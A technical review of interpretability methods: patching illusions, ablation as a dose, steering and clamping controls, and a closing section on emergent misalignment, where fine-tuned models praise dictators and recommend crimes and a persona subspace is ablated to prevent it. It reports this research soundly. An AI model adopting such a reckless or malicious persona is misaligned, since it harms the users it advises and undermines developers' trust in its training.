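In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion". They see such pathways as part of how networks represent information, and argue that the test for them can lead researchers to reject a correct explanation.

Their main example is a small network that Makelov and colleagues had used. It takes a number x, computes h = (x, 0, x) and outputs 2h₂ + h₃, which equals x. The signal travels through h₃, so (0, 0, 1) is the faithful direction. Part of this direction is disconnected, because lowering h₂ by 1 while raising h₃ by 2 leaves the output unchanged. Removing that part leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching from x = 5 into x = 1 along the full direction raises the output from 1 to 5, but patching along the remainder raises it to 1.8, a fifth of the change. The test would therefore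 reject the direction that carries the signal. The illusory direction in this network, (1, 1, 0)/√2, would keep two-fifths of its effect, so it would do better on the test than the faithful one.

However, the calculation depends on the length of the remainder, which the original code rescales to one. Patching along the rescaled remainder, (0, 2, 1)/√5, gives 5, the full effect, so the faithful direction passes the test. The illusory direction has the same remainder, so it passes too. Wu and colleagues note the rescaling but incorrectly say that it makes the faithful direction look even worse. This network is too simple to show whether the rescaled test works in a real MLP, which has hundreds of outputs.

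The wider argument does not depend on that calculation. Wu and colleagues point out that nothing keeps the differences between ordinary prompts out of the disconnected dimensions. A faithful direction may therefore have a large disconnected part, so finding one is not suspicious in itself. Which direction counts as faithful can also depend on how a researcher divides up the network. Makelov and colleagues concede that rotating the hidden layer of the small network makes the illusory direction play the role of the faithful one. They also accept that the MLP might contain two real signals that normally cancel, but think this unlikely because almost every MLP between two communicating heads would then have to contain such a pair.

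Wu and colleagues also object to measuring the effect by the fall in logit difference. A 46.7% fall takes the average from 3.5 to about 1.9, which leaves the right name more than six times as likely as the wrong one. The model chose the wrong name in only 4.2% of cases, which Wu and colleagues read as a failure to find any relevant structure. Makelov and colleagues had defended the measure in their original paper, arguing that several components usually contribute to a signal and that three with an effect this large would reliably change the answer. Their measure is better than the count of wrong answers for detecting a partial contribution, but worse for judging whether the behaviour changed.

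The objection to Makelov and colleagues' factual-recall experiments is stronger. They trained each direction on a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. As Wu and colleagues argue, the search then only had to find a direction that produced one known answer, and many directions could do that.

The two sides differ less on necessity claims than their wording suggests. When Wu and colleagues ran the search themselves, the residual-stream direction changed the answer as intended in about 70% of cases and the MLP direction in about 4%, and they conclude that the MLP carries hardly any information about name position. They would call a well-supported case of a dormant pathway "latent causal structure". That reasonably describes what the model could do, but a behaviour does not require a pathway that stays inactive whenever the behaviour normally occurs.

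### Comparing a part with the whole

The clearest sign of a problem with the learned direction came from comparing its effect with that of copying the whole MLP activation. Tanyel and Ayvaz turn this comparison into a general check in *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026). Copying a whole activation involves no training, so its effect comes entirely from differences the network itself produced.

Let Δ be the difference between the two activations, and let w be the gradient of the output score, which gives the score's sensitivity to each entry. For small changes,

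effect of copying along a unit vector d = (w·d)(d·Δ)

effect of copying everything = w·Δ

The effects of copying along each direction in a complete orthogonal set add up to the effect of copying everything. In the two-entry example, Δ = (2, 0) and w = (0, 1), so copying everything has no effect. Copying along (1, 1)/√2 has an effect of 1, and copying along (1, −1)/√2 has an effect of −1. One direction can have a larger effect than copying everything only when the remaining directions have a combined effect of the opposite sign. A structured complement control can reveal this because it tests the orthogonal direction, which has a large opposite effect. Random directions in a large space would have almost no effect, so they would not reveal it.

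The largest effect from copying a single direction is (w·Δ + ‖w‖‖Δ‖)/2. For a single pair of prompts, this exceeds the effect of copying the whole activation unless w and Δ point the same way. For example, if Δ = (1, 0) and w = (1, 1), copying the whole activation has an effect of 1, but copying the best direction has an effect of 1.207. A search that rewards large effects can therefore overstate the effect of the difference even when the network does use it.

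Tanyel and Ayvaz tested 14 models with between 124 million and 32 billion parameters. Copying the whole of the last state before the output from another prompt has exactly the same effect as replacing the prompt. Directions trained to make the other prompt's answer as likely as possible had a larger effect, with each model's median between 1.64 and 3.00 times that of replacing the prompt. When training started from the same directions but aimed to match the effect of replacing the prompt, the result was typically within 3% of that effect. The excess therefore came mostly from the training objective.

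They also compared learned directions with whole activations at 18,221 places inside six smaller models. The learned direction had a significantly larger effect at 16,489 of these places. At 4,300 places, it changed the output even though copying the whole activation had no significant positive effect, either alone or together with one other part of the sentence. Most of these changes were small, with a median of 4% of the effect of replacing the prompt. Holding the model's attention patterns fixed removed 75% of their combined size. A learned direction can make later tokens attend to a place that they would not attend to as a result of the natural difference between the prompts.

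Tanyel and Ayvaz connect these cases to two ways, distinguished by Grant and colleagues (2026), that an intervention can produce unnatural activations. A harmless departure changes only what does not affect behaviour, as when the disconnected entry in the example goes from 1 to 5. A pernicious departure activates a hidden pathway, as when the dormant entry goes from 0 to 1. The size of a departure does not determine which kind it is. The pernicious patch in the example produces (0, 1), which has the same length as the ordinary activations. More generally, copying along one direction never moves an activation further than copying the whole activation.

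This comparison gives a necessity test a reference activation from an ordinary prompt. If a clamp stops a behaviour, but copying in the whole activation at the same place from a matched prompt without the behaviour does not stop it, then the clamp has an effect that the natural difference between the prompts does not have there. The clamp's effect is then poor evidence that the behaviour requires the direction.

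Comparing the effect of copying a direction with the effect of copying everything cannot by itself show whether the model uses that direction. The residual direction that Makelov and colleagues accept as faithful also has a larger effect than copying everything, 140.7% against 123.6%, so a larger effect does not prove that a direction is unused. A zero effect from copying everything does not prove that the model ignores that place either, since another place may carry the same signal. Tanyel and Ayvaz tested only copying between prompts, and warn that their numbers do not apply to ablation or steering. They used base models, which have not been trained to follow instructions.

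Their results still suggest that directions optimised for their effect, like those that Wollschläger and colleagues found for refusal, need the most caution. If all the pairs differ along one line, a difference-in-means direction should in theory have the same effect as the whole activation. In the measurements inside the network, its total effect was 0.88 times that of the whole. This theoretical prediction does not apply to optimised directions.

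### Small effects that hide a real contribution

Testing attention heads one at a time can make a layer's attention appear to play no part in a behaviour. Wu and colleagues trained a separate direction on each attention head in layer 8, and none of these directions ever changed the answer as intended. A direction trained on the layer's combined attention output did so in about 48% of cases.

Later components can also respond to an ablation. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, review several examples of this self-repair:

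- In *Interpretability in the Wild*, ablating the name movers led backup name movers to contribute to the right answer. Negative name movers, which normally oppose that answer, had less effect.
- McGrath and colleagues (2023) observed compensation between the layers of Chinchilla 7B and called it the Hydra effect. MLPs near the end of that model normally lower the score of the leading token.
- McDougall and colleagues (2023) found a head in GPT-2 small that suppresses whichever token the model is about to predict. When an ablation weakens the prediction, the suppression weakens too.
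- Rushing and Nanda found late MLP neurons that oppose an earlier head and relax when a researcher ablates it. They concluded that self-repair is noisy and unlikely to have a single explanation.

Suppose a head adds 3 to the logit difference, and a later component subtracts 1 in response. Ablating the head removes both effects, so the logit difference falls by 2 and the researcher underestimates the head's own contribution by a third. If a backup head then adds 1.5, the logit difference falls by only 0.5.

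If the model still gives the right answer with a head ablated, the answer does not require that head. But the model may still use the head on ordinary prompts, as with refusals that survive an ablation.

### Ablation as a dose

Ahmad and colleagues propose that some later components already oppose the ablated one in the unmodified model, and that ablation only reduces what they oppose. Much apparent repair would then not be a reaction to damage. They test this by measuring how far each clamp moves a component relative to the difference between two matched prompts.

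Let a be the component's activation on the prompt under study and a′ its activation on a partner prompt with the opposite answer. Let m be their midpoint and Δ = a′ − a. Clamping the activation to a value v then gives a dose

λ = 2(m − v)/Δ

A dose of 1 leaves the activation unchanged, 0 removes the difference between the two prompts, and −1 sets the activation to its value on the partner prompt. At doses below −1, the clamp reverses the signal more strongly than the partner prompt does.

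In the running example from the start, a target prompt has a coordinate of 12 and an ordinary prompt 10. Each clamp then gives the two prompts opposite doses:

| Clamp value | Dose on the target prompt | Dose on the ordinary prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 11 (midpoint) | 0 | 0 |
| 10 (ordinary value) | −1 | 1 |
| 9.5 (value from another prompt) | −1.5 | 1.5 |
| 0 | −11 | 11 |

Zero ablation here reverses the signal on the target prompt at 11 times its normal strength and amplifies it 11 times on the ordinary prompt, rather than removing it. If the behaviour instead occurred on prompts with a coordinate of 10, zero ablation would push those prompts further towards the behaviour, which could then survive even though it depends on the coordinate.

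Mean ablation does better on average but not on every pair. Suppose the mean is 11 and two matched prompts have coordinates of 12.2 and 11.8. These coordinates differ by only 0.4 and their midpoint is 12, so clamping to the mean gives a dose of −5 on the first prompt and 5 on the second. Ahmad and colleagues conclude that the data, not the researcher, determine the dose in zero, mean and resample ablation.

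They then measured how later components respond. The contribution E of a later component is the fall in the model's preference for its answer when that component takes its value from the partner prompt. For doses between −1 and 1, they propose a straight line:

E(λ) = own + γλ

The constant "own" is the component's contribution when the dose is 0, and γ is how strongly its contribution depends on the signal. A component with negative γ is a counterweight, and one with positive γ is a relay. For instance, if own is 0.5 and γ is −1.5, the component contributes −1 in the unmodified model, 0.5 when the signal is gone, and 2 when the signal is reversed. The component appears to compensate for the change in the signal, although own and γ stay the same.

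Ahmad and colleagues tested this on four instruction-tuned models from different families, asking each to judge whether factual statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for 53% to 57% of the total measured effect on the verdict. Of the 81 later directions these neurons could influence, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero; 52 of these were counterweights and 16 were relays. One neuron in Gemma went from opposing the verdict by 2.1 in the unmodified model to supporting it by 3.9 at strong doses.

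Ahmad and colleagues fitted the line at doses of 1, 0 and −1, and it also predicted the responses at 0.5 and −0.5, with a median error of at most 9% of each direction's response range. This is evidence against a backup that switches on suddenly, but many smooth curves look nearly straight over so short a range. The evidence that these components oppose the verdict before any ablation is therefore stronger than the evidence that the response is exactly linear.

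The model's weights provide some further support. Later directions tended to have larger slopes when their input weights more closely matched what the main neurons write, with rank correlations of 0.55 to 0.82. The match predicted a direction's ordinary contribution about as well, so it is not specific evidence for compensation.

Seven of the ten heads that the intervention could reach in GPT-2 small followed the line on indirect object identification, and all seven were counterweights. Ahmad and colleagues therefore interpret the backup effect in those heads as reduced opposition. The other three heads did not follow the line, so other forms of backup remain possible.

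Normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the compensation checked in the true-or-false task, whereas Rushing and Nanda concluded that it explained part of the self-repair they observed. The two findings do not necessarily conflict, because Rushing and Nanda ablated whole heads, which can shorten the residual stream, while giving a neuron its value from the opposite prompt may not.

A researcher testing necessity can use the dose to check that a clamp removes a signal instead of reversing or amplifying it. Calculating the dose requires a matched partner prompt, and the result becomes unstable when the two prompts' activations are nearly equal. Ahmad and colleagues claim a linear response only for doses between −1 and 1, because the response levels off below −1. Their main study covers one task, scored at a single answer token, and they chose later directions whose output weights had a readable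 link to truth or falsity. They leave open whether the account holds for longer generated answers or for signals spread over many components.

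## Cooperation and derailed answers: clamps compared with random directions

Two experiments from 2026 used random directions as a control for a learned one. Clamping random directions strongly changed one model's choices in a game, while ablating a random direction barely affected how often another model asked for clarification. The results differ partly because clamping to a distant value moves the activation a long way along any direction, whereas ablation removes only the activation's existing component along that direction.

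### Clamping a cooperation direction

In *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*, Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026) had models play the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets 3 points, and if both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. Defecting therefore scores more whatever the other player does. Llama-3-8B-Instruct defected in almost every round, while three larger models always cooperated when they had to answer without reasoning first.

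Lekeas and Stamatopoulos intervened only on the 8B model. They used 50 prompts, each describing 5 to 24 earlier rounds in which both players had defected, and measured the probability that the model's next token would be "Cooperate" rather than "Defect". This probability averaged 0.393 without an intervention.

They reused a saved cooperation direction unchanged, a difference in means from layer 22. The clamp set the coordinate along this direction to a value c at the last token in layer 22. As c increased from −30 to 30, the probability of cooperating rose steadily from 0.000 to 0.925, and short samples of the model's text stayed fluent. For steering, they added αv at every token in layers 20, 22 and 24. This raised the probability to 0.821 at α = 10, but the text was already degrading at that strength, and it collapsed into repetition from α = 20.

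These results support the claim that clamping the direction affects cooperation, but they are weak evidence that cooperation requires the direction. The 8B model mostly defects, so raising c tests whether the direction is sufficient to produce cooperation. The larger models do cooperate, but nobody intervened on them.

Ahmad and colleagues also point out that a constant clamp can remove the differences that a signal makes between prompts and shift the signal's overall level, but can't reverse those differences or create new ones. The rise from 0.000 to 0.925 is a response to the overall level, so it could occur even if the coordinate hardly varied between ordinary prompts, as with a dormant direction.

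A necessity test would set the coordinate to a neutral value on prompts where the model normally cooperates. A table of sample texts suggests that zero might have little effect on these prompts. It gives a probability of 0.389 at c = 0 and 0.376 at α = 0. The table labels both rows as having no intervention, but an unmodified model should give the same probability both times on the same prompts. If the c = 0 row is really a clamp to zero, ablating the direction at that one place barely changed the model's choice.

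### The same method finds another axis

Lekeas and Stamatopoulos then extracted the direction again from three new sets of prompts. The new directions had cosines of about 0.98 or more with one another, but between −0.011 and −0.016 with the original. The table gives the probability of cooperating for each direction:

| Direction | Steering, α = 10 | Steering, α = 40 | Clamp, c = −30 | Clamp, c = 30 |
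|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.821 | 0.953 | 0.000 | 0.925 |
| Re-extracted, set A | 0.120 | 0.996 | 0.048 | 0.081 |
| Re-extracted, set B | 0.464 | 0.998 | 0.020 | 0.506 |
| Re-extracted, set C | 0.179 | 0.997 | 0.034 | 0.206 |
| Random 0 | 0.006 | 0.001 | 0.786 | 0.111 |
| Random 1 | 0.684 | 0.157 | 0.039 | 0.064 |
| Random 2 | 0.188 | 0.100 | 0.858 | 0.038 |

Strong steering produced cooperation along both the original and the new direction, but clamping to 30 reliably produced it only along the original. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos conclude that the original direction is special, because they think a clamp works only if the component it replaces carries the decision.

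Steering and clamping can give different results for at least two reasons. Unlike steering, a clamp removes the activation's existing component along v, as the formula in *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026) shows, so it changes the activation less when the coordinate is already near c. In this experiment, steering changed the activations at every token, so it could affect the information the last token received from earlier ones.

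A strong push can also change the output directly. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) approximates the effect of steering by passing the added vector through the model's output stage. On this account, steering works when the vector makes the right output tokens more likely, whether or not the model normally uses that direction.

Much of the disagreement between steering and clamping comes from comparing them at different strengths. Steering at α = 10 adds 10 at each of three layers, or 30 in total at the last token, which is about as much as a clamp to 30 adds to a coordinate near zero. At this strength, steering gave 0.120, 0.464 and 0.179 for the re-extracted directions, and the clamp gave similar values of 0.081, 0.506 and 0.206. Steering with these directions produced near-certain cooperation only at α = 40, which adds 120 in total.

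Such strong pushes may have little in common with what happens on ordinary prompts. Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, steered two models towards tasks such as translating English into Spanish. They also measured how much the activation changed when the prompt's examples demonstrated the task correctly instead of being scrambled. The vectors that worked were 77 and 26 times as long as the median change, and steering by only that natural amount had little effect.

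Two of the three random directions controlled the choice almost as strongly as the original direction, which is the main problem for the claim that the original direction is special. Along random direction 2, the probability fell from 0.858 at c = −30 to 0.038 at c = 30. Because the sign of a random direction is arbitrary, this is equivalent to a rise from 0.038 to 0.858, nearly as large as the original direction's. Random direction 0 gives a rise from 0.111 to 0.786 in the same way. The table covers only the two ends of the range, so these random directions may not have changed the choice as steadily in between.

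Clamping any of the re-extracted directions to −30 nearly eliminated cooperation. For sets A and C, clamping to 30 also reduced it well below 0.393. A likely explanation for the drop at both values is that clamping these directions disturbs the model generally. Another possibility is that the ordinary coordinate lies outside the range from −30 to 30, in which case both clamps push it the same way.

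The new directions agree closely with one another, so sampling noise can't explain why they differ from the original. The choice of prompts is a more likely explanation. The experiment's paired prompts contrasted games in which the opponent had kept defecting with games in which it had kept cooperating, and the model favoured "Defect" on all 100 of them. If the new sets had the same design, their difference in means mostly represents the opponent's past moves rather than the model's choice. "Difference in means at layer 22" is therefore not enough to identify a cooperation direction. A claim that cooperation requires the direction must also specify the prompts, and other researchers must be able to recover the direction from them.

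In the Stag Hunt game, two players who both hunt a stag get 4 points each, but a player who hunts it alone gets nothing, while hunting a hare is safe. Steering along the original direction moved the model towards the hare, the less cooperative choice. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos treat this as evidence that the direction does more than encode the word "Defect". They may be right, but the result is hard to reconcile with calling it a cooperation direction.

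Another experiment by Shih and colleagues gives much better evidence of use. They fine-tuned models to write down a running state after each move in a sequence, then edited one hidden part of the state inside the model without changing the text. In their main model, the next state matched the result of applying the next move to the edited state 80% of the time on one version of the task and 91% on another. Edits of the same rank in random subspaces or in the orthogonal complement did this about 2% of the time. When they changed the next move, the result changed to match, which would not happen if the edit only pushed the model towards one answer.

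### Ablating a direction for derailed answers

*From Behavior to Mechanism* examines requests with a mild conflict of values, such as a request for help comforting a friend whose father has just died. It classifies an answer as derailed if it asks for clarification, goes off task, or otherwise doesn't clearly comply, refuse or offer an alternative. Llama-3.3-70B gave derailed answers to 42 of 100 such requests, typically by asking a clarifying question. That is sometimes the best response, so the label may make the behaviour sound worse than it is.

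Other language models labelled the answers by majority vote. They agreed only moderately on these requests, scoring 0.533 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

The direction was the difference between the average activations for derailed answers and those for other answers, measured at layer 40 just before the answer began. It was fitted on 50 requests and tested on the other 50, and then the halves were swapped. Each ablation covered all 80 layers.

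| Number of requests out of 50 | First half | Second half |
|---|---|---|
| Derailed, no ablation | 21 | 23 |
| Derailed, learned direction ablated | 9 | 5 |
| Derailed, random direction ablated | 19 | 23 |
| Stopped being derailed when the learned direction was ablated | 14 | 18 |
| Became derailed when the learned direction was ablated | 2 | 0 |

These results are strong evidence that ablating the learned direction reduces derailed answers. Ablation stopped 32 of the original 44 derailed answers, or 73%. If all 44 requests had what the direction carries, and ablation removed exactly that, the probability of necessity would be 0.73. The first-half totals, 21 before ablation and 9 after, don't show that two answers became derailed.

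Under the heading "Is the direction necessary?", the paper concludes that the direction accounts for most of the behaviour but not all of it. Since 12 of the original derailed answers remained derailed after the ablation, the results don't support the claim that these answers always require the direction. They could support the weaker claim that derailed answers become about two-thirds less common without it (14 instead of 44), but only if the ablation removed the direction and little else.

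Some answers may have survived because the requests lead to clarifying questions by another route. The ablation may also have left part of the signal in place, because other layers could represent the same distinction along different directions from the one at layer 40. The experiment included no refit check, but there is weak evidence that the information wasn't confined to one axis. Directions fitted with ridge regression on the two halves had a cosine of only 0.29, yet both distinguished the held-out requests about as well as the difference in means did.

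Steering along the direction with α = −12 at layer 40 stopped all the derailed answers in the first half, including those that remained after the ablation. This does not show that the remaining ones depended on the direction. The change was about as large as a typical activation at that layer, which has a length of 12.1, so it may have overridden some other cause.

The learned direction may also partly represent the ambiguity of a request, as well as a tendency to derail. Ambiguity would be a natural reason to ask for clarification. A probe on Llama-3.2-1B, a much smaller model that had not written any of these answers, predicted which requests the 70B model would derail on with an accuracy of 0.72, where chance is 0.5. A probe on the 70B model's own activations reached 0.87. The paper attributes the smaller model's accuracy to the ambiguity of the requests. A structured control could test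 whether the direction represents ambiguity by ablating an ambiguity direction estimated from unrelated requests.

The random control can't address this possibility, and it was also a weak test of general disturbance. The paper describes the random direction as having the same norm as the learned one, but a direction's norm doesn't affect ablation, which removes only the activation's component along that direction. For a random direction in 8,192 dimensions, this component's length at layer 40 is typically about 12.1/√8192 ≈ 0.13, or about 1% of the activation's length.

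Ablating the random direction nevertheless changed the wording of 42 of 50 answers in one half and 44 of 50 in the other. The paper takes this as a sign that the control was not inert. The changed wording does confirm that the control had some effect, but not that it disturbed the model as much as ablating the learned direction did. Under greedy decoding, a tiny change can alter one token, which then affects the rest of the answer.

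### What to match a random control on

A steering control is easy to match on length, because a researcher can add a random vector as long as the steering vector. For an ablation control, the researcher can subtract as much length along the random direction as ablation removed along the learned one, as Mazaheri did for the language directions.

Luo and colleagues instead match how much each direction disturbs next-token probabilities on unrelated prompts, measured by KL divergence. For a small push of length c along v, they approximate this disturbance as

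disturbance ≈ ½c²vᵀFv

where the matrix F describes how sensitive the probabilities are to changes in each direction. If vᵀFv is 4 for the learned direction and 1 for a random one, the random push must be twice as long to cause the same disturbance. This can make a random control much harder to beat. In their experiment on Qwen3-14B, the learned direction had an effect of 4.23, and 5% of the random directions had effects above 2.35, more than half as large.

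Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, compared three kinds of control for contrastive activation addition, which steers with the average difference between activations for two opposite answers. The experiment covered seven behaviours, including sycophancy and refusal, in four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Raj chose steering strengths that limited the loss of accuracy on three general benchmarks, and this gave 109 distinct settings. The learned directions raised the probability of the intended answer on new questions by an average of 0.124.

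Raj tested 20 control directions of each kind in every setting. The last column counts the settings in which the learned direction had a larger effect than the 97.5th percentile of the controls:

| Control | Average gain | Settings where the learned direction won |
|---|---|---|
| Random, matched on length | 0.001 | 105 of 109 |
| Learned from shuffled labels | 0.001 | 79 of 109 |
| Random, matched on disturbance of unrelated prompts | 0.003 | 92 of 109 |

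The last column shows clear differences between the three controls, although they are almost equally ineffective on average. In 30 settings, at least one of the 20 shuffled directions did as well as the learned one. This doesn't show in the average because some shuffled directions push the model towards the intended answer and others away from it, so their effects cancel.

A shuffled direction can do well simply because it resembles the learned one. Let dᵢ be the difference within pair i, and u the unit vector along the average difference. Luo and colleagues show that the cosines between shuffled directions and u have a standard deviation of approximately

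A = rms(dᵢ·u) / rms(‖dᵢ‖)

where rms is the root mean square over the pairs. If every difference has length 5 and a component of length 3 along u, A is 0.6. Collecting more pairs doesn't reduce it.

When random directions were matched on disturbance, at least one of them equalled the learned direction in 17 settings, compared with 4 when they were matched on length. However, Raj could match only 82% of the controls in Mistral on disturbance, and two directions that disturb unrelated prompts equally may not disturb the target prompts equally. Matching on disturbance is also harder with ablation, which has no strength to adjust, so a researcher would have to remove more random directions or subtract a larger random component.

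*Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026) divides each effect by the spread of the control effects in the same model. In the Prisoner's Dilemma experiment, clamping the original direction to 30 raised the probability of cooperating by 0.53, which is less than 1.5 times the standard deviation of the changes from the six random clamps. This estimate is rough because it is based on only three random directions, but it makes the clamp look much less specific than the steady rise to 0.925 does.

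Raj's controls are good evidence that the steering effects usually depend on the learned direction, not just on the size of the intervention. Raj adds that this doesn't make the direction a unique mechanistic representation of the behaviour. The experiment didn't ablate any of these directions, so the behaviours might continue without them.

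## Emergent misalignment: removal during and after training

In most of the experiments so far, researchers intervened on a trained model while it processed a prompt. Researchers can also project a direction out during training, which tests whether the model needs the direction to acquire a behaviour rather than to show it later.

Emergent misalignment is broad misalignment that a model acquires from narrow training. Betley and colleagues further trained (fine-tuned) an aligned model on 6,000 examples of code with security flaws. The model then praised dictators and recommended crimes in answer to questions unrelated to code. The effect largely disappeared when the training data presented the same code as material for a security course. Training on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous advice about extreme sports can also cause emergent misalignment. One proposed explanation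 is that the model already represents a reckless or malicious persona, which narrow training strengthens on every topic.

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* tests this explanation by removing a persona subspace, a small set of learned directions, during and after fine-tuning. The study has one author, Mohammed Suhail B Nadaf, and covers one model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, so its results need to be confirmed by other researchers and on other models.

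### Extracting the subspace before fine-tuning

Nadaf extracted the subspace from the original model, before any of the fine-tuning, and used the same saved copy in all the removal experiments. The extraction had four steps:

1. The model answered a question under a neutral system prompt.
2. It then processed that answer twice more, once after a system prompt that described the writer as giving dangerously reckless guidance, and once after a prompt that described the writer as careful and helpful.
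3. Nadaf averaged the activations over the answer in each case and subtracted the second average from the first.
4. He repeated this with 12 pairs of prompts in each of four domains (medicine, finance, sports and code) and kept the directions that best captured the differences, up to four at each of layers 18, 24 and 30.

The answer's wording is identical in both passes, so the difference comes from the description of the writer and anything else that differs between the two system prompts, such as their length.

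A reckless writer might also have a different style, so Nadaf extracted subspaces for style and topic in the same way. He pooled each subspace over many layers and found that about 18% of the persona subspace lay inside the style subspace and about 10% inside the topic subspace. The persona subspace is therefore mostly distinct from both, but not independent of style.

### Removal at two different times

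Let the columns of Q be the subspace's directions at one layer. Ablating them all replaces each activation h with

h − QQᵀh

Nadaf applied this operation at the three layers, at every token, throughout fine-tuning on risky financial advice. He switched it off before testing, so the tested model could use the subspace again. In a separate experiment, he applied the same operation to a published model that was already misaligned, but only while it generated its answers.

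A larger language model scored each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence, so nonsense did not count. The tests used 83 questions and excluded answers close to the topic of the training data. The last column of the table shows how often the model behaved as trained when answering questions on that topic.

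| Removed component | When | Misaligned answers (%) | Narrow behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 27.7 | 0.902 |
| Persona subspace | During training | 0.0 | 0.000 |
| Persona subspace, minus its overlap with the assistant direction | During training | 0.0 | 0.002 |
| Random subspace of equal rank | During training | 27.5 | 0.894 |
| None (published model) | – | 27.9 | – |
| Persona subspace | After training | 17.7 | – |
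| Random subspace of equal rank | After training | 28.2 | – |

According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), a single misalignment rate depends on the judge, the threshold and the questions. This dependence is unlikely to explain the result of removing the subspace during training, because average alignment rose from 34.0 to 93.4 and average coherence from 85.9 to 96.3. It could more easily explain the partial reduction from removal after training.

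### Forming a disposition and expressing it

Fine-tuning does not produce broad misalignment if the subspace is removed during training, which supports the claim that the model needs the subspace to become misaligned. A model that is already misaligned also stops giving misaligned answers when the subspace is removed while it writes them. This supports a separate claim, that the model needs the subspace to express misalignment it has already learned.

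Evidence for the formation claim should be counted in training runs rather than answers. Nadaf pooled three runs with the subspace removed, and none of their 2,100 answers was misaligned. When the training data was extreme-sports advice, the misalignment rate was also 0.0% with the removal, compared with 25.9% without it. After two passes through the training data, the rates were 0.02% and 25.3%. These results are consistent evidence that removing the subspace prevents broad misalignment in this model, but they come from only a few runs.

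For the expression claim, the cases are answers from a single trained model. If the subspace was active in every misaligned answer, and the projection removed only what it carries, Tian and Pearl's lower bound puts the probability of necessity at

(27.9 − 17.7) / 27.9 ≈ 0.37

This is close to Nadaf's estimate that the projection removed 36.0% of the misalignment (interval 16.6% to 51.9%). The true probability could be higher if the projection also caused some new misaligned answers. But the misalignment rate was still nearly two-thirds of the original, so the result does not support the claim that misaligned answers in general require the subspace.

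Neither claim implies the other. Fine-tuning might need the subspace at first and then develop other ways to produce the same answers, so removing it later would change little. Fine-tuning might also develop another way when the subspace is blocked, even though a normally trained model depends on it. In *BLOCK-EM* (2026), misalignment eventually returned with continued training despite constraints on chosen features inside the model, which gives some reason to expect the second possibility. Nadaf saw no such return after two passes, but longer training might produce one.

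Nadaf gives two possible reasons why removal after training was only partly effective. The trained model may have other ways to produce misaligned answers, or the operation may be weaker when applied after training. The second is plausible because he projected out the subspace at only three of 48 layers, so the layers between and after those three could write the same components back.

The number of layers also seems to matter in a larger model of the same family. Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on bad medical advice and estimated a persona direction from its misaligned and aligned answers. Ablating the direction in one band of layers reduced misaligned answers from 21.4% to 9.8%, while a random ablation left the rate near 22%. Ablating it at all layers reduced the rate to 3.1%, but the answers also became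 less coherent, which could explain some of the further drop because incoherent answers never count as misaligned.

Nadaf also tested the opposite intervention by adding the subspace's main direction to the original model, without fine-tuning. As he increased the strength, misaligned answers rose from 0.0% to 45.4%, while at least 98% of answers remained coherent. At the highest of these strengths, the added vector was 30% as long as a typical activation. A random vector of equal length produced no misaligned answers. This is good evidence that the direction is sufficient to cause misalignment, but it does not show whether fine-tuned models depend on it.

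### Blocking the activations and blocking the weights

Fine-tuning could raise the persona signal by changing the weights to write more of it into the residual stream. Nadaf tested this by training only the matrices that write attention and MLP outputs into the stream, and removing from each gradient the part that would change their output in the persona subspace. The rate of misaligned answers was 26.6%, compared with 26.7% without this filter. The model also kept its narrow behaviour.

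This result narrows the formation claim, because it shows that misalignment can form even when the weight updates do not write directly along the subspace. The filter did not keep the subspace out of the activations, since the original weights could still write along it and changes elsewhere in the model could make them write more. Projecting the subspace out of the activations also blocked these indirect routes at the three layers.

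The activation experiment also trained more kinds of matrices than the other filter experiment, so Nadaf compared each result only with its own control.

### What the controls rule out

The persona subspace overlaps with a direction associated with the model's default assistant persona (average cosine 0.565), so projecting out the subspace could have changed how the model behaves as an assistant in general. For the confound-removed control from the worked example, Nadaf subtracted the overlap and trained another model with the remaining subspace projected out. Misaligned answers stayed at 0.0%, and average alignment was 92.4.

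A cosine of 0.565 corresponds to about 32% of a direction's squared length, so the overlap was large enough for this control to be informative. The assistant direction is not needed to explain the result. But both versions of the experiment reached zero, so they can't show whether the assistant component contributed. Projecting out only the assistant direction would test this, and Nadaf lists no such experiment. The control also covers only one direction, so other features of assistant behaviour could remain in the subspace.

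The random subspace control matches the rank of the persona subspace but not how much of the activation it carries. Before the experiment, Nadaf decided to rely mainly on adding the direction if the activations barely lay along the persona subspace. This condition was not met, so the typical coordinate along at least one of the persona directions was 5% or more of the activation's length. Along a random direction, it would be about 0.9%.

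The projection therefore removed much more from the activations than the control did. Nadaf also used the same random subspace in all three training runs, so the runs measure variation in training but not variation between random subspaces.

The style and topic subspaces would have been better controls than a random subspace, because Nadaf extracted them by the same method and they would probably contain more of the activation. If projecting out style during training had left misalignment near 27%, the case for the persona subspace would be much stronger. His list of experiments does not include this test either.

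### The loss of the narrow behaviour

Before running the experiment, Nadaf required the narrow behaviour to stay within five percentage points of its normal level, but it fell from 0.902 to 0.000. The formation claim is meant to explain how a narrow lesson spreads. A model that never learned to give reckless financial advice has no such lesson to spread, so any intervention that blocked learning would also prevent broad misalignment.

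Nadaf gives several reasons why the collapse is hard to interpret:

- **The two measures share a score.** Both come from the judge's alignment score, with a threshold of 50 for the narrow behaviour and 30 for broad misalignment. Anything that raises alignment on every topic therefore removes both. For the same reason, a model trained on harmless data scored 1.000 on its narrow task under the same projection, which is not independent evidence that the projection preserves learning.
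- **The other controls can't settle it.** The narrow behaviour survived removal of the random subspace, but alignment hardly changed in that experiment, so the shared score had no reason to change.
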